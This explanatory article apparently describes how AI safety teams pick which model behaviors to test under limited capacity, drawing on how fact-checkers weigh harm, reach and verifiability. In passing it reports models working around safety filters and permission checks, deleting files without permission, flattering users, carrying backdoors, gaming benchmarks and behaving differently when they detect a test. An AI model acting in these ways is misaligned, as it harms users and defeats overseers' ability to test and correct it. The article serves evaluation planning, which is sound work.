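# Choosing which AI model behaviors to test when testing capacity is limited

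## Why can a safety team not test every behavior?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large AI models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of data to write text, produce computer code and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Safety teams test these models for ways they could do harm, both before release and often afterward. Some teams work for the developer, and others work for government institutes, universities or specialist organizations. No team can test everything, so someone decides what it tests, and that decision limits what anyone later knows about the model.

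### Basic terms

A model behavior is something an AI model does in a describable kind of situation, such as flattering a user who presents a poor business plan or deleting files without permission while tidying a folder. An evaluation is a planned test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way so that testers can compare models.

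In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, pointed out in 2025 that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none.

An audit is a structured examination of a model or its developer, often by outsiders, that ends in a judgment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to an audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

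Testers also distinguish a model's capabilities, or what it can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, from its propensities, or what it tends to do. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, lists fourteen capabilities, including offensive hacking and evading human oversight. It separately lists ten propensities, including discriminatory bias and "hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact).

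A model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but almost always refuse to, and a tester who sees only the refusals could wrongly conclude that it lacks the skill. Partly for this reason, the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, places tests of maximum capability before the developer adds safeguards, and tests of the safeguards afterwards.

Capabilities and propensities also need different evidence. One clear success can establish a capability, but a propensity is a rate, and low rates take many runs to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model. Monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. If a behavior occurs once in 10,000 runs,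 a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers can raise the rate by building situations that tempt the model, but then they have to choose which situations to build.

### A list without an end

A team testing whether a model deletes files without permission might think of 20 situations in which this could happen, such as freeing disk space or merging two projects. If the model works in 10 languages, with 5 sets of tools, for 4 kinds of user, and the developer has 3 versions of it in use, there are 20 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 12,000 combinations to test. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the team runs each combination 8 times, which takes 96,000 runs for this one behavior. Adding a sixth factor with only two values, such as whether the user is in a hurry, would double the number of runs.

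Testing a sample of these combinations is often enough, since most may turn out alike, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will differ. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that sampling a model's answers cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs, and that the results depend heavily on the techniques a tester uses to draw out a behavior.

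The list of behaviors is also open-ended. The EU *Code of Practice* describes its lists of capabilities and propensities as non-exhaustive, and new abilities bring behaviors that no one had thought to list. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to speak, red-teamers discovered that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, which no one had intended (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*).

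A safety team may also need to repeat tests it has already run. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards again whenever the developer trains the model further, adds a tool or builds the model into a larger system. Two versions of the same model can also differ enough to affect an assessment. For its tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gave red-teamers a variant without the usual safeguards. It suspected that this variant's scientific weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's, which slightly lowered its confidence in the assessment.

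### What runs short

Against this stands a team's evaluation capacity: the staff, expertise, time, computing power and model access that it has for testing.

Expert staff are the first constraint, because testing for a dangerous skill requires someone who has that skill. The EU *Code of Practice* requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk being tested. It suggests that a qualified evaluator has a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, has developed a widely used evaluation method, or has worked in the field for three years. The Code seems to allow for a shortage of such people. A developer may proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none who are qualified, but it must account for the added uncertainty.

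Large companies can recruit many testers. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes several weeks of red-teaming by more than 70 experts from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. But expertise in one subject is of little use in testing another. A virologist's work adds nothing to a test of election misinformation in Hindi, so a team's choice of experts partly determines what it will test.

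Time is the best publicly documented limit on testing. The EU *Code of Practice* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers usually get less, as the figures below show. Most of these figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of statements from system cards and METR's reports. Its author, miclchen, compiled it with the help of an AI model and spot-checked it. It covers only releases for which someone disclosed the testing time, so the typical time could be longer or shorter.

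| Model and release | Outside tester | Time for testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
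| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic |

A short testing window limits which tests evaluators can run, as well as how many. With three weeks or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests. They rely on public benchmarks and basic prompting, and mostly find obvious problems. For Claude Opus 4.6, the testing organization Apollo Research expected that the experiments it wanted would take a long time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. In its ten days with Mythos 5.1, METR ran three tasks and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Longer windows can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the testers have examined what is effectively a different model.

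Agents cost more to test than chatbots because an agent may take dozens of steps on one task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The average was about $1.84 a run, but costs varied widely. Running one agent once through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, cost up to $2,829. One pass through PaperBench, in which the agent must reproduce twenty research papers, cost about $9,500. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of taking one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running the most expensive model once through one coding benchmark cost more than $2,200.

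Those prices cover running each test once, and a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Hugging Face notes that on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed on all eight runs. Running each test eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Researchers could cut the computing needed for older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but for agent benchmarks the best factor so far is between 2 and 3.5. Testers can also cap how much computing an agent may use, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that modest limits understate what models can do on hacking tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of benchmarking has held steady or risen, even though the price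 of a given level of performance has dropped sharply. Some newer models cost thousands of dollars to test on a single benchmark.

At $1.84 each, the 96,000 runs in the file-deletion example would cost about $177,000. A developer that spends $50 million to $100 million on training a model can afford that for one behavior or even ten. Testing 200 behaviors this way would cost more than $35 million, and part of that cost would recur with every new version. University groups and government institutes can afford to test far fewer behaviors this way.

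Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which a tester can only send inputs and read outputs, from deeper kinds that let the tester inspect or alter the model's internal workings. Outside testers often get only black-box access, which has proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on harmful behavior). Developers limit access partly because they fear leaks.

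Even with black-box access, evaluators cannot always test a model fully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in June 2026, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or Anthropic's filters sent those prompts to a weaker model.

Access before release is even less secure. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launch. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, observed that a later review can still find problems, but that AISI had lost the period in which the developer can change safeguards before launch. Later that month, the White House asked for American review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testing (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 12 October it had dropped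 the request, and Britain's AI minister said that the institute would keep its early access (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). A team whose access is this uncertain can hardly plan its tests more than one release ahead.

Finally, people have to read the results. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of the leaderboard's 21,730 runs, reading them all would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The 96,000 runs on file deletion would take more than four years. Skipping this step is dangerous because scores can be wrong for mundane reasons. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one benchmark as originally built, and that faults in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on two other benchmarks. The leaderboard's staff removed one agent setup only after an analysis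 of the logs showed that test data had leaked into it. AI graders now do much of the reading, and programs can write many of the test cases, but someone still has to check the graders.

### Which behavior, and which test

A team chooses which behavior to test and which test to use for it, and these two choices are easy to confuse. In its guide to AI safety evaluations, CSET treats them as separate steps, deciding first what to measure and then how. Its example is the worry that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. To test for this, a team could score the model's answers to biology questions, or it could compare how quickly people draw up a plan with and without the model. The two tests may give different results, and neither measures an actual attack.

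A developer can drop a test and still assess the capability it measured. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research skill on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already exceeded the best human scores on many of them. It still assessed the skill in other ways, chiefly by watching how the model performed in the daily work of Anthropic's researchers. If Anthropic had stopped examining research skill altogether, it would have changed which behaviors it tests, and better tests of other behaviors would not have made up for that. Most technical writing on evaluation is about choosing tests. Choosing behaviors comes earlier and gets less attention, and it is the main subject from here on.

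Any rule that decides what a team checks or tests first is a priority scheme, even if nobody has written it down. Fact-checkers, who also face far more claims than they can check, have had to think about their priority schemes for years. At AI developers, internal teams generally make the first decisions, as Ahmad and colleagues explain, because they see the early results and know what the model can probably do. CSET adds that the choice of testers and scenarios already puts some harms ahead of others. Even a team that has never discussed priorities has a scheme. If it reruns its previous tests, on the subjects its staff happen to know, in the days left before the release, it is putting familiar behaviors ahead of those for which nobody has built a test.

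## How do fact-checkers decide which claims to check?

Fact-checkers find out whether public claims are true and publish the answer with the evidence. Full Fact (2025), an independent British fact-checking organization, says its staff can go through only a tiny fraction of what politicians, newspapers and social media users put out each day. Fact-checkers often cite three criteria for choosing claims: severity (how bad the harm would be if it happened), reach (how many people encounter the claim), and verifiability (whether evidence exists that could settle whether the claim is true). They mostly agree that all three matter but combine them in quite different ways.

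### From noticing a claim to choosing it

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, had 26 employees in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *PolitiFact*. Its journalists look for statements to check in transcripts, speeches, campaign brochures, television and social media, and take suggestions from readers, according to PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*. They then ask five questions about each statement. Is it rooted in a verifiable fact? Does it seem misleading or sound wrong? Is it significant, and not just a slip of the tongue? Are others likely to repeat it? Would a typical person hear it and wonder whether it is true?

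These questions have hardly changed since PolitiFact's co-founder published them in *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013). They come from news judgment, and none of them mentions harm. PolitiFact says it chooses the most newsworthy and significant claims. It also tries to pick statements from both main American parties "without keeping count", but it checks the party in power more often, so its choices affect whose errors are recorded.

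Fact-checkers can ask these questions only about claims that catch their attention. In an interview published by the American Press Institute, a fact-checking editor described a morning discussion and a spreadsheet of candidate claims. The team mainly picks claims that sound wrong or make someone wonder if they could be true, so a false claim that sounds plausible to everyone on the team may never reach the spreadsheet.

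Full Fact searches more systematically. One staff member monitors senior politicians' morning interviews, and others work through newspapers, websites and social media on a rota. AI tools scan transcripts of broadcasts and podcasts, and are especially useful for finding repeats of claims the team has already checked. For example, Full Fact has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases. Because it did the research long ago, each new correction takes little work.

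Full Fact chooses among the claims it finds by looking at prominence, repetition and harm. An error by the prime minister on national radio will usually come before one by a local councillor on local radio. The staff also consider how wrong the claim is, whether they can get it corrected and whether readers have asked about it. Full Fact says that this is "not an exact science". *How we fact check*, which sets out Full Fact's standing rules, gives priority to claims with the most potential to harm people's lives. It says these could be claims that people have shared widely or that newspapers have featured prominently. Full Fact therefore treats reach partly as a sign of harm and partly as a separate criterion.

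*Some Observations on Fact-Checking Work with Implications for Computational Support* (Procter, Arana-Catania and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in late 2021 with eight people at Full Fact and a large British news organization. One fact-checker had just dealt with a claim by speakers on a television program that 90% of people in hospital with COVID were unvaccinated. The fact-checker had recently written about the subject, so recognized the error at once, and put the real figure at about 36%. The potential for harm was fairly low, because the speakers were right in their main point that vaccination greatly reduces the risk of going to hospital. But the fact-checker still thought the claim was important to check, because it had been broadcast nationally and people had made it many times before.

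Another claim came from a well-known author, who wrote in a weekly magazine that the vaccines could not stop the virus from spreading. This could mean that vaccination does not prevent every infection, which is true, or that it makes no difference to the spread, which the fact-checker could show to be false. The team decided to check the second meaning, based on the rest of the article. Fewer people would see the article than a television program, but the claim had more potential for harm because the article argued carefully from data and might persuade its readers.

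Fact-checkers often return to claims they first decided not to check. The news organization watched claims about ivermectin, a drug that some people promoted as a COVID treatment, for months before publishing a check. One of its fact-checkers said the claims became worth checking when anti-vaccine groups began making money from the drug and people rushed out to buy it. By then, some of the harm that justified the check had already begun.

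### Harm first, but mostly by judgment

Sehat, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation as a Harm*, interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries, most of them at organizations with more than 12 employees. All 23 said they would prioritize misinformation that could cause physical harm, mainly claims that provoke violence against a group or lead people to make bad decisions about their health. One Indian fact-checker recalled a rumor about child kidnapping that had caused several deaths. Many also worried about harm to society, such as a loss of trust in elections, often because violence could follow. The researchers did much of their recruiting in late 2021, which may help explain why vaccines came up so often.

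When the researchers asked fact-checkers whether they could check everything they thought important, the great majority said no. Few described an established method for assessing harm or ranking claims. Teams discussed possible claims in meetings or chat groups, sometimes disagreed, and sometimes let each person choose with advice from someone senior. Money also influenced the choice. Some social media platforms paid their fact-checking partners by the number of checks completed, which gives a team a reason to prefer claims it can settle quickly. Other fact-checkers felt pressure to cover what people were already discussing because it would bring visitors to their site.

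Sehat and colleagues responded with a questionnaire, the FABLE framework, to make these discussions more systematic. Its five dimensions are fragmentation, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. For example, they discuss the actionability, believability and likelihood of spread of a post, shared on several platforms, claiming that women who take a COVID-19 vaccine cannot get pregnant. The assessments of fragmentation and exploitativeness below come from applying the framework's questions to the same post.

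| Dimension | What a fact-checker looks for | The vaccine claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Damage over time to trust in institutions, science, the media or other people | High, since it fits a larger story that health authorities cannot be trusted |
| Actionability | Signs that the message will set off harmful action, such as a call to act, a date or a person's address | Low, since it contains no call to act and no plan |
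| Believability | A lack of good public information against the claim, or a source with a large following and unclear editorial control | Possibly high, depending on tone, audience and format |
| Likelihood of spread | Spreaders with a broad reach or a record of passing on rumors | High, since it is already on several platforms |
| Exploitativeness | Use of fear, complicated content or the weaknesses of a particular group | High, since it plays on fear of infertility and few readers can judge the medicine |

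The vaccine claim's low rating for actionability seems odd, since every fact-checker interviewed put physical harm first. But the main questions about actionability are about whether a message urges people to do something, and the vaccine claim does harm when people don't get vaccinated. A team that relied on actionability alone would underrate the claim.

Sehat and colleagues allow for this by separating the kind of harm from its magnitude. The five dimensions help a team compare claims of a similar kind, such as two health rumors, but they can't be used to decide whether a threat to people's health matters more than damage to a candidate's reputation. Sehat and colleagues think an organization should decide such questions in advance, through research, policy and discussion.

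For the same reason, the framework gives no total score. One of the four fact-checking experts who reviewed it warned against adding the dimensions together. Suppose a team scores each dimension from 0 to 3 and adds the scores. A post that gives a man's address and urges readers to attack him tonight might get 3 for actionability and 0 for everything else, a total of 3. A vague rumor about a bank might get 1 on every dimension, a total of 5, so the team would check the rumor first.

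All four reviewers thought the framework matched their own understanding of harm, but Sehat and colleagues concede that four opinions are not a robust test. The questionnaire also takes time to fill in, and fact-checkers are short of time.

### Forecasting the harm of a single claim

FABLE describes features that tend to make misinformation harmful. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organization Africa Check, tries to work out what a particular claim could cause, and through whom. He set out his model in a 2025 book, *Fake News – What's the Harm?*, and explains it step by step in *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026). He built it by examining 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and comparing those that had contributed to harm with similar ones that had not. Because fact-checkers had already chosen all 250, the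 sample provides little evidence about the claims they tend to pass over.

Harm here means an injury that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence, a distorted public policy or damage to a business. A false belief or a moment of anger does not count by itself. To conclude that a claim could contribute to a specific harm, a user of the model needs research showing that claims of this type have contributed to such harm before, and evidence that the conditions for it exist now. Requiring a past record guards against far-fetched fears but makes the model less useful for kinds of harm that nobody has yet seen.

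The user then works through three questions in order.

The first question is whether believing the claim would give people a substantively false understanding. If a news report names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash, readers still learn that a plane crashed, why, and how many people died. A report that names the wrong winner of an election misleads readers about the main point. If a claim is only narrowly inaccurate, the user records no potential for harm and stops.

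Next, the user asks whether enough people believe the claim to cause the specific harm. "Enough" may be one person or many thousands. In 2016, thousands of Americans believed "Pizzagate", a false story that powerful people were abusing children in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, and it took only one of them to attack the restaurant. Thousands of people would have to believe and act on a false claim for it to cause a boycott that hurts a large company or to change the result of an election. The user therefore names the harm first, estimates how many people it would take, and then looks at how far the claim has spread and how people have responded. If there are no responses to look at, the user judges how believable the claim is from features such as its plausibility, repetition, emotional effect and source.

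A few kinds of false claims can do harm even if nobody believes them. Among the 250 claims, Cunliffe-Jones found false stories that damaged the mental health of the traumatized people they were about, false headlines that spread computer viruses when people clicked on them, and false numbers that officials used in bureaucratic procedures. The user checks for such cases before counting how many people believe a claim.

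The last question is whether believers have both the capacity and the motivation to act, either now or later if the claim keeps coming back. For example, a woman who believes the vaccine claim can act on it if someone offers her a vaccine, and she has a motive if she hopes to have children. She may refuse the vaccine and fall seriously ill, so one believer is enough for individual harm, but it would take many refusals to weaken a whole community's protection. Where no vaccine is available, the belief does no immediate harm, but it could once supplies arrive.

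This means that view counts alone are not enough to judge reach. A post that 200 people see can be urgent if one of them is ready to commit violence, while a false claim about a company may need a million readers before it hurts sales. A team that ranks claims by audience size will do well with claims that could affect boycotts or elections, but badly with claims that could prompt a lone attacker.

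The main evidence on how the model works in practice comes from a six-month trial in 2024, described in CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*. CAMRI is the media research institute at the University of Westminster, where Cunliffe-Jones developed the model. He and staff from Africa Check, the news agency AFP and Full Fact turned the model into two questionnaires. Fact-checkers answered the first, which had seven questions, while deciding what to check, when they still knew little about the claim. They answered the second, which had 14, after finishing a check, to reach a firmer judgment. The trial covered 100 false claims and their possible consequences in eight fields, from physical health to business and the economy.

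Two doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison studied the trial and found that the shorter questionnaire made users think more critically before pursuing a claim. It also helped them notice harmful scenarios they had first missed and filter out claims with little potential for harm. This is evidence that fact-checkers found the tool useful, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were right. Some of the organizations' staff had also helped design the questionnaires, so they were not typical users. Trials have since spread to the Middle East, and Cunliffe-Jones reports that the model is part of a 2026 study for the UK's AI Security Institute on the effects of AI-generated misinformation.

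Cunliffe-Jones himself lists two main open questions. The first is consistency, since different people and organizations may answer the same questions differently. The Wisconsin researchers also called this a challenge, and CAMRI expects that solving it will take changes to the questionnaires and more training. The second is the accuracy of the model's forecasts, which he wants independent researchers to compare with what happened afterward.

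For that comparison, fact-checkers would also need to record the claims they judged harmless. If a team records only the 40 claims it expected to do harm, and 10 of them do, it learns that 30 were false alarms but learns nothing about the harmful claims it wrongly judged harmless. The Wisconsin researchers recommended keeping the full record for this purpose.

### Which criteria exclude a claim outright?

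FABLE and the harm model deal mainly with severity and reach. But a fact-checker may be sure a claim is dangerous and still be unable to act on it.

*The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025) distinguishes two reasons fact-checkers may be unable to check a claim. Cazzamatta interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analyzed 3,154 articles published in 2022 by more than 20 organizations in eight countries. A claim is checkable if it is the sort of statement that evidence could settle, and verifiable if enough data and other resources are available. A South African fact-checker in Sehat's interviews gave examples of claims that aren't checkable: that Biden is a better president than Trump (an opinion), that the ice caps will melt by 2050 (a prediction), and that "a lot of people" want to ban guns (too vague). A statement about what a company did last month is checkable, but the company may hold the evidence.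 A Ukrainian fact-checker described writing to the press office of a large international corporation and getting no reply.

An opinion will not become checkable with time, but a fact-checker can sometimes pick out a factual statement within it. If a claim can't be checked because evidence is missing, that evidence may turn up later, or a better-connected organization may be able to get it. Many of the fact-checkers Sehat and colleagues interviewed set aside claims that would take too long and returned to them after the easier ones.

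Cazzamatta found that fact-checkers treat checkability, verifiability and virality (whether a claim has already spread widely) as prerequisites. They weigh other factors, such as how prominent the source is and how timely the claim is, only when a claim meets all three. A criterion used this way is a gate, which excludes any item that fails it, however well the item does on other criteria. With a score, a strong result on one criterion can make up for a weak result on another.

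Verifiability makes sense as a gate that every claim must pass, however serious, because fact-checkers publish verdicts backed by evidence. A team that spends three days on a terrifying rumor without reaching a conclusion has nothing to publish.

*Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2025) studied how people combine the criteria. The 16 participants were 14 fact-checkers and 2 researchers with fact-checking experience. They used a search tool containing claims about COVID-19. AI models had estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely each claim was to be verifiable, harmful, false and of interest to the public. Participants used sliders to give each criterion a weight from 0 to 1. To rank the claims, the tool multiplied each estimate by its weight, squared the results and added them up.

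A tool that adds scores in this way sets no minimum for any one criterion. Suppose a rumor scores 0.1 for verifiable and 0.9 on the other three criteria, while a duller claim scores 0.9 for verifiable and 0.6 on the rest. With every slider at 1, the rumor gets 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.44 and the duller claim gets 0.81 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.89. The rumor ranks first even though it probably can't be verified. If the user leaves "verifiable" at 1 and lowers the other sliders to 0.7, the scores become about 1.20 and 1.34, and the duller claim ranks first.

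Many participants used the sliders in roughly this way. Liu and colleagues found that people kept the weight of a prerequisite high throughout, changed the weights of important but more contextual criteria from one search to the next, and gave little or no weight to the rest. Six participants said they looked for verifiable claims first, and one called verifiability "non-negotiable". They then tended to weigh harm and public interest together.

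The weights participants set on the sliders differed from the importance ratings they had given beforehand. On the five-point rating scale, harm had the highest average, 4.81, and verifiability the lowest, 4.44. On the sliders, verifiability had the highest average weight, 0.77, compared with 0.62 for harm and 0.39 for public interest. With so few participants, most of these gaps could be due to chance, and only the low weight on public interest stood out statistically. Participants disagreed most about verifiability. Its median rating was 5, but three people considered it the least important of the four criteria.

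Three participants from India put harm ahead of verifiability. One said that if a statement was really harmful, the team would try to balance it with other relevant opinions even when there was no fact to check. A team willing to do this has much less reason to screen out claims it can't check.

Sehat and colleagues found that fact-checkers selected claims mostly ad hoc, while Liu and colleagues saw a hierarchy in how they selected them. Both could be right, since people may follow a consistent order without a written procedure. But the tool's four labeled sliders may also have encouraged a tidy order. Only eight of the 16 participants clearly showed all three levels, six showed two, and two showed no hierarchy.

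Even when no criterion is a strict requirement, one that can be measured can influence decisions more than it should. *What makes a claim checkworthy?* (2025) combined interviews with ten German and Austrian fact-checkers with an analysis of 9,189 claims linked from fact-checking articles. Teams discussed how much a claim mattered to people's lives, but had no figures for it. They could use likes and shares to estimate a claim's reach, and reach clearly affected whether they checked it. They often checked material from alternative media only if people had also shared it on social media, where its reach was easier to estimate.

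### When checking a claim could spread it

Fact-checkers have another reason to wait until a claim has spread widely. If few people have heard a false claim, a fact-check may introduce it to many more. First Draft's *Vaccine Insights Flexible Learning Course 8* (2021), training material from an organization that taught journalists about misinformation, describes a "tipping point", which a claim reaches when it leaves its original community, crosses to other platforms and starts to spread quickly. Reporting on the claim before then may help it spread. The tipping point can't be set at a fixed number of views, because it depends on the size of the platforms and publications involved and their audiences.

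An editor in Procter's interviews considered a claim's spread and severity, and also whether checking it would draw more attention to it. The editor found this third test especially difficult because their news organization has a large audience. A check by a small website is less likely to amplify a claim, so whether a claim is worth checking could depend on which organization would publish the check.

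One of Liu's participants said that fact-checking a claim that could cause harm but interests few people might just "give it more fuel". Severity is usually a reason to check a claim, but on this view, the more dangerous an obscure claim is, the more careful a team should be about publicizing it.

Ignoring a false claim can also do harm. The American Press Institute's *The sound of silence* reports that journalists who spoke to the researcher Whitney Phillips would list the dangers of amplification and then immediately those of doing nothing. *From Margins to Mainstream*, by the American health policy organization KFF, warns that unchecked misinformation can leave a gap where people looking for reliable information find none. One way to fill that gap is to publish accurate information on the subject early, while limiting repetition of the false claim.

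Waiting for the tipping point works best when a claim does harm only if many people believe it, because the growing audience gives some warning. If one believer is enough to cause harm, as in the attack on the pizza restaurant, the warning may come too late. A team can reduce this risk by quietly collecting evidence early and holding the article until the claim spreads.

Fact-checkers still have to know how far a claim has spread, which is hard on end-to-end encrypted messaging apps because outsiders cannot read the messages. One of Liu's participants in India treated a harmful claim as viral "in some sense" if it reached the team's WhatsApp helpline, even when a search of Facebook and Twitter turned up only a few posts. When a claim spreads through private groups, a message from a reader may be a fact-checker's only evidence of its reach.

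## How can harm, reach and verifiability be applied to a model's behavior?

A safety team can apply the fact-checkers' three criteria to model behaviors, though reach and verifiability need some adapting. Harm applies directly, as the severity of a behavior's consequences. A chatbot that praises a poor business plan might lead a user to lose their savings, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder might destroy a small company's customer records.

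A behavior's reach is the number of occasions on which it could occur. For flattery, these are the conversations in which someone asks what the model thinks of their work or plans, whether or not the model then flatters them. For deleted files, they are the tasks in which an agent has permission to delete something. The same behavior can therefore have a large reach in one product and almost none in another built on the same model.

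For a model's behavior, verifiability becomes measurability, meaning whether a team can build a test whose result tracks the harm it is worried about. Testers usually have to produce their own evidence, while fact-checkers usually look for evidence that already exists, such as hospital statistics. A team can easily count how often a model praises bad business plans. But the count is a useful guide to harm only if models that flatter more in the test also lead more people into bad decisions, which is much harder to find out.

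### Where the comparison breaks down

Fact-checkers choose among claims that people have already made, but a team testing a model before release may have to imagine a behavior that nobody has seen. People who list possible failures in advance can miss common ones, even in familiar work. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared 22 incidents reported by hospital staff over three years with lists that two teams of staff had made of the ways treatment with two antibiotics could go wrong. Nine of the incidents were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. The sample is small, but a team listing the possible behaviors of a new model has even less experience to draw on. However, the team has a chance to fix a problem before anyone is hurt, which a fact-checker rarely gets.

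A fact-checker who establishes what a company did last month has also normally settled the matter, whereas a test only estimates how often a model does something. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which AI agents attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. That suggests a success rate of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

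The rate can also change with each version of a model. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, failed all ten attempts at the same attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April, succeeded in six of ten, although an earlier evaluation of it had recorded three. A safety team therefore can't assume that last year's result still applies to the current model, whereas Full Fact can reuse its research on hospital waiting lists whenever someone repeats the error.

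Fact-checkers are also separate from the people whose claims they check. A politician can't choose which of their statements Full Fact examines, but an AI developer chooses many of the tests for its own model and can train the model on them. A model trained until it passes a flattery test may have learned to handle only the kinds of question in that test. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) points out that red-teamers who work for the developer may have conflicting incentives, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. It adds that large AI companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. The essay is by Microsoft researchers and draws on their earlier work, not on a new study of red teams.

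*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from a workshop of 22 experts. Participants were concerned that benchmarks can be gamed and that a model can tell when it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Fact-checking a claim doesn't change the claim, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Combining the criteria into expected harm

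A team can combine severity and reach by estimating expected harm, the average amount of harm to be expected over a period such as a year:

H = E × p × h × s

Here E is the number of occasions on which the behavior could occur, p is the share of those on which it does, h is the chance that harm follows when it occurs, and s is the severity of that harm. Cunliffe-Jones considers a factor similar to h when he asks whether people who believe a false claim are able and motivated to act on it. Measurability isn't part of the formula, but it affects how well anyone can know the inputs.

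Risk analysts in many industries use formulas of this kind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the frequency of events that could start a chain leading to harm, the probability that the whole chain follows, and the size of the harm. For misuse of AI, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. Separating p from h helps in planning tests because tests can measure how often a model behaves badly but usually not what happens afterward.

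The figures below are invented and describe one year's use of an imaginary model. One unit of severity is a serious harm to one person, such as the loss of their savings.

| Behavior | Occasions (E) | Rate (p) | Chance of harm (h) | Severity (s) | Expected harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flattery | 1,000,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 1 | 500 |
| Help with making a weapon | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
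| Destructive action by an agent | 100,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| Slow political influence | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 to 1,000 |

In this example, the model flatters users 50 million times a year, and one time in 100,000 this causes someone serious harm, for a total of 500 cases. People try 1,000 times to get help with a weapon capable of mass killing, and the model gives useful help ten times. Each of those ten successes has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack, which would do a million units of harm. An agent takes 1,000 destructive actions, 100 of which do lasting damage worth two units each. For slow political influence, such as a slight slant in millions of answers, the team doesn't know how often the model nudges people's views or how often a nudge has any effect, so it can only give a wide range.

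The order of the behaviors depends on the rule the team uses to rank them.

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | Weapons help | Agent action | Flattery | Unknown |
| Reach alone | Flattery | Agent action | Weapons help | Unknown |
| Expected harm | Weapons help | Flattery | Agent action | Anywhere from joint first to last |
| Expected harm with a measurability gate | Weapons help | Flattery | Agent action | Excluded |
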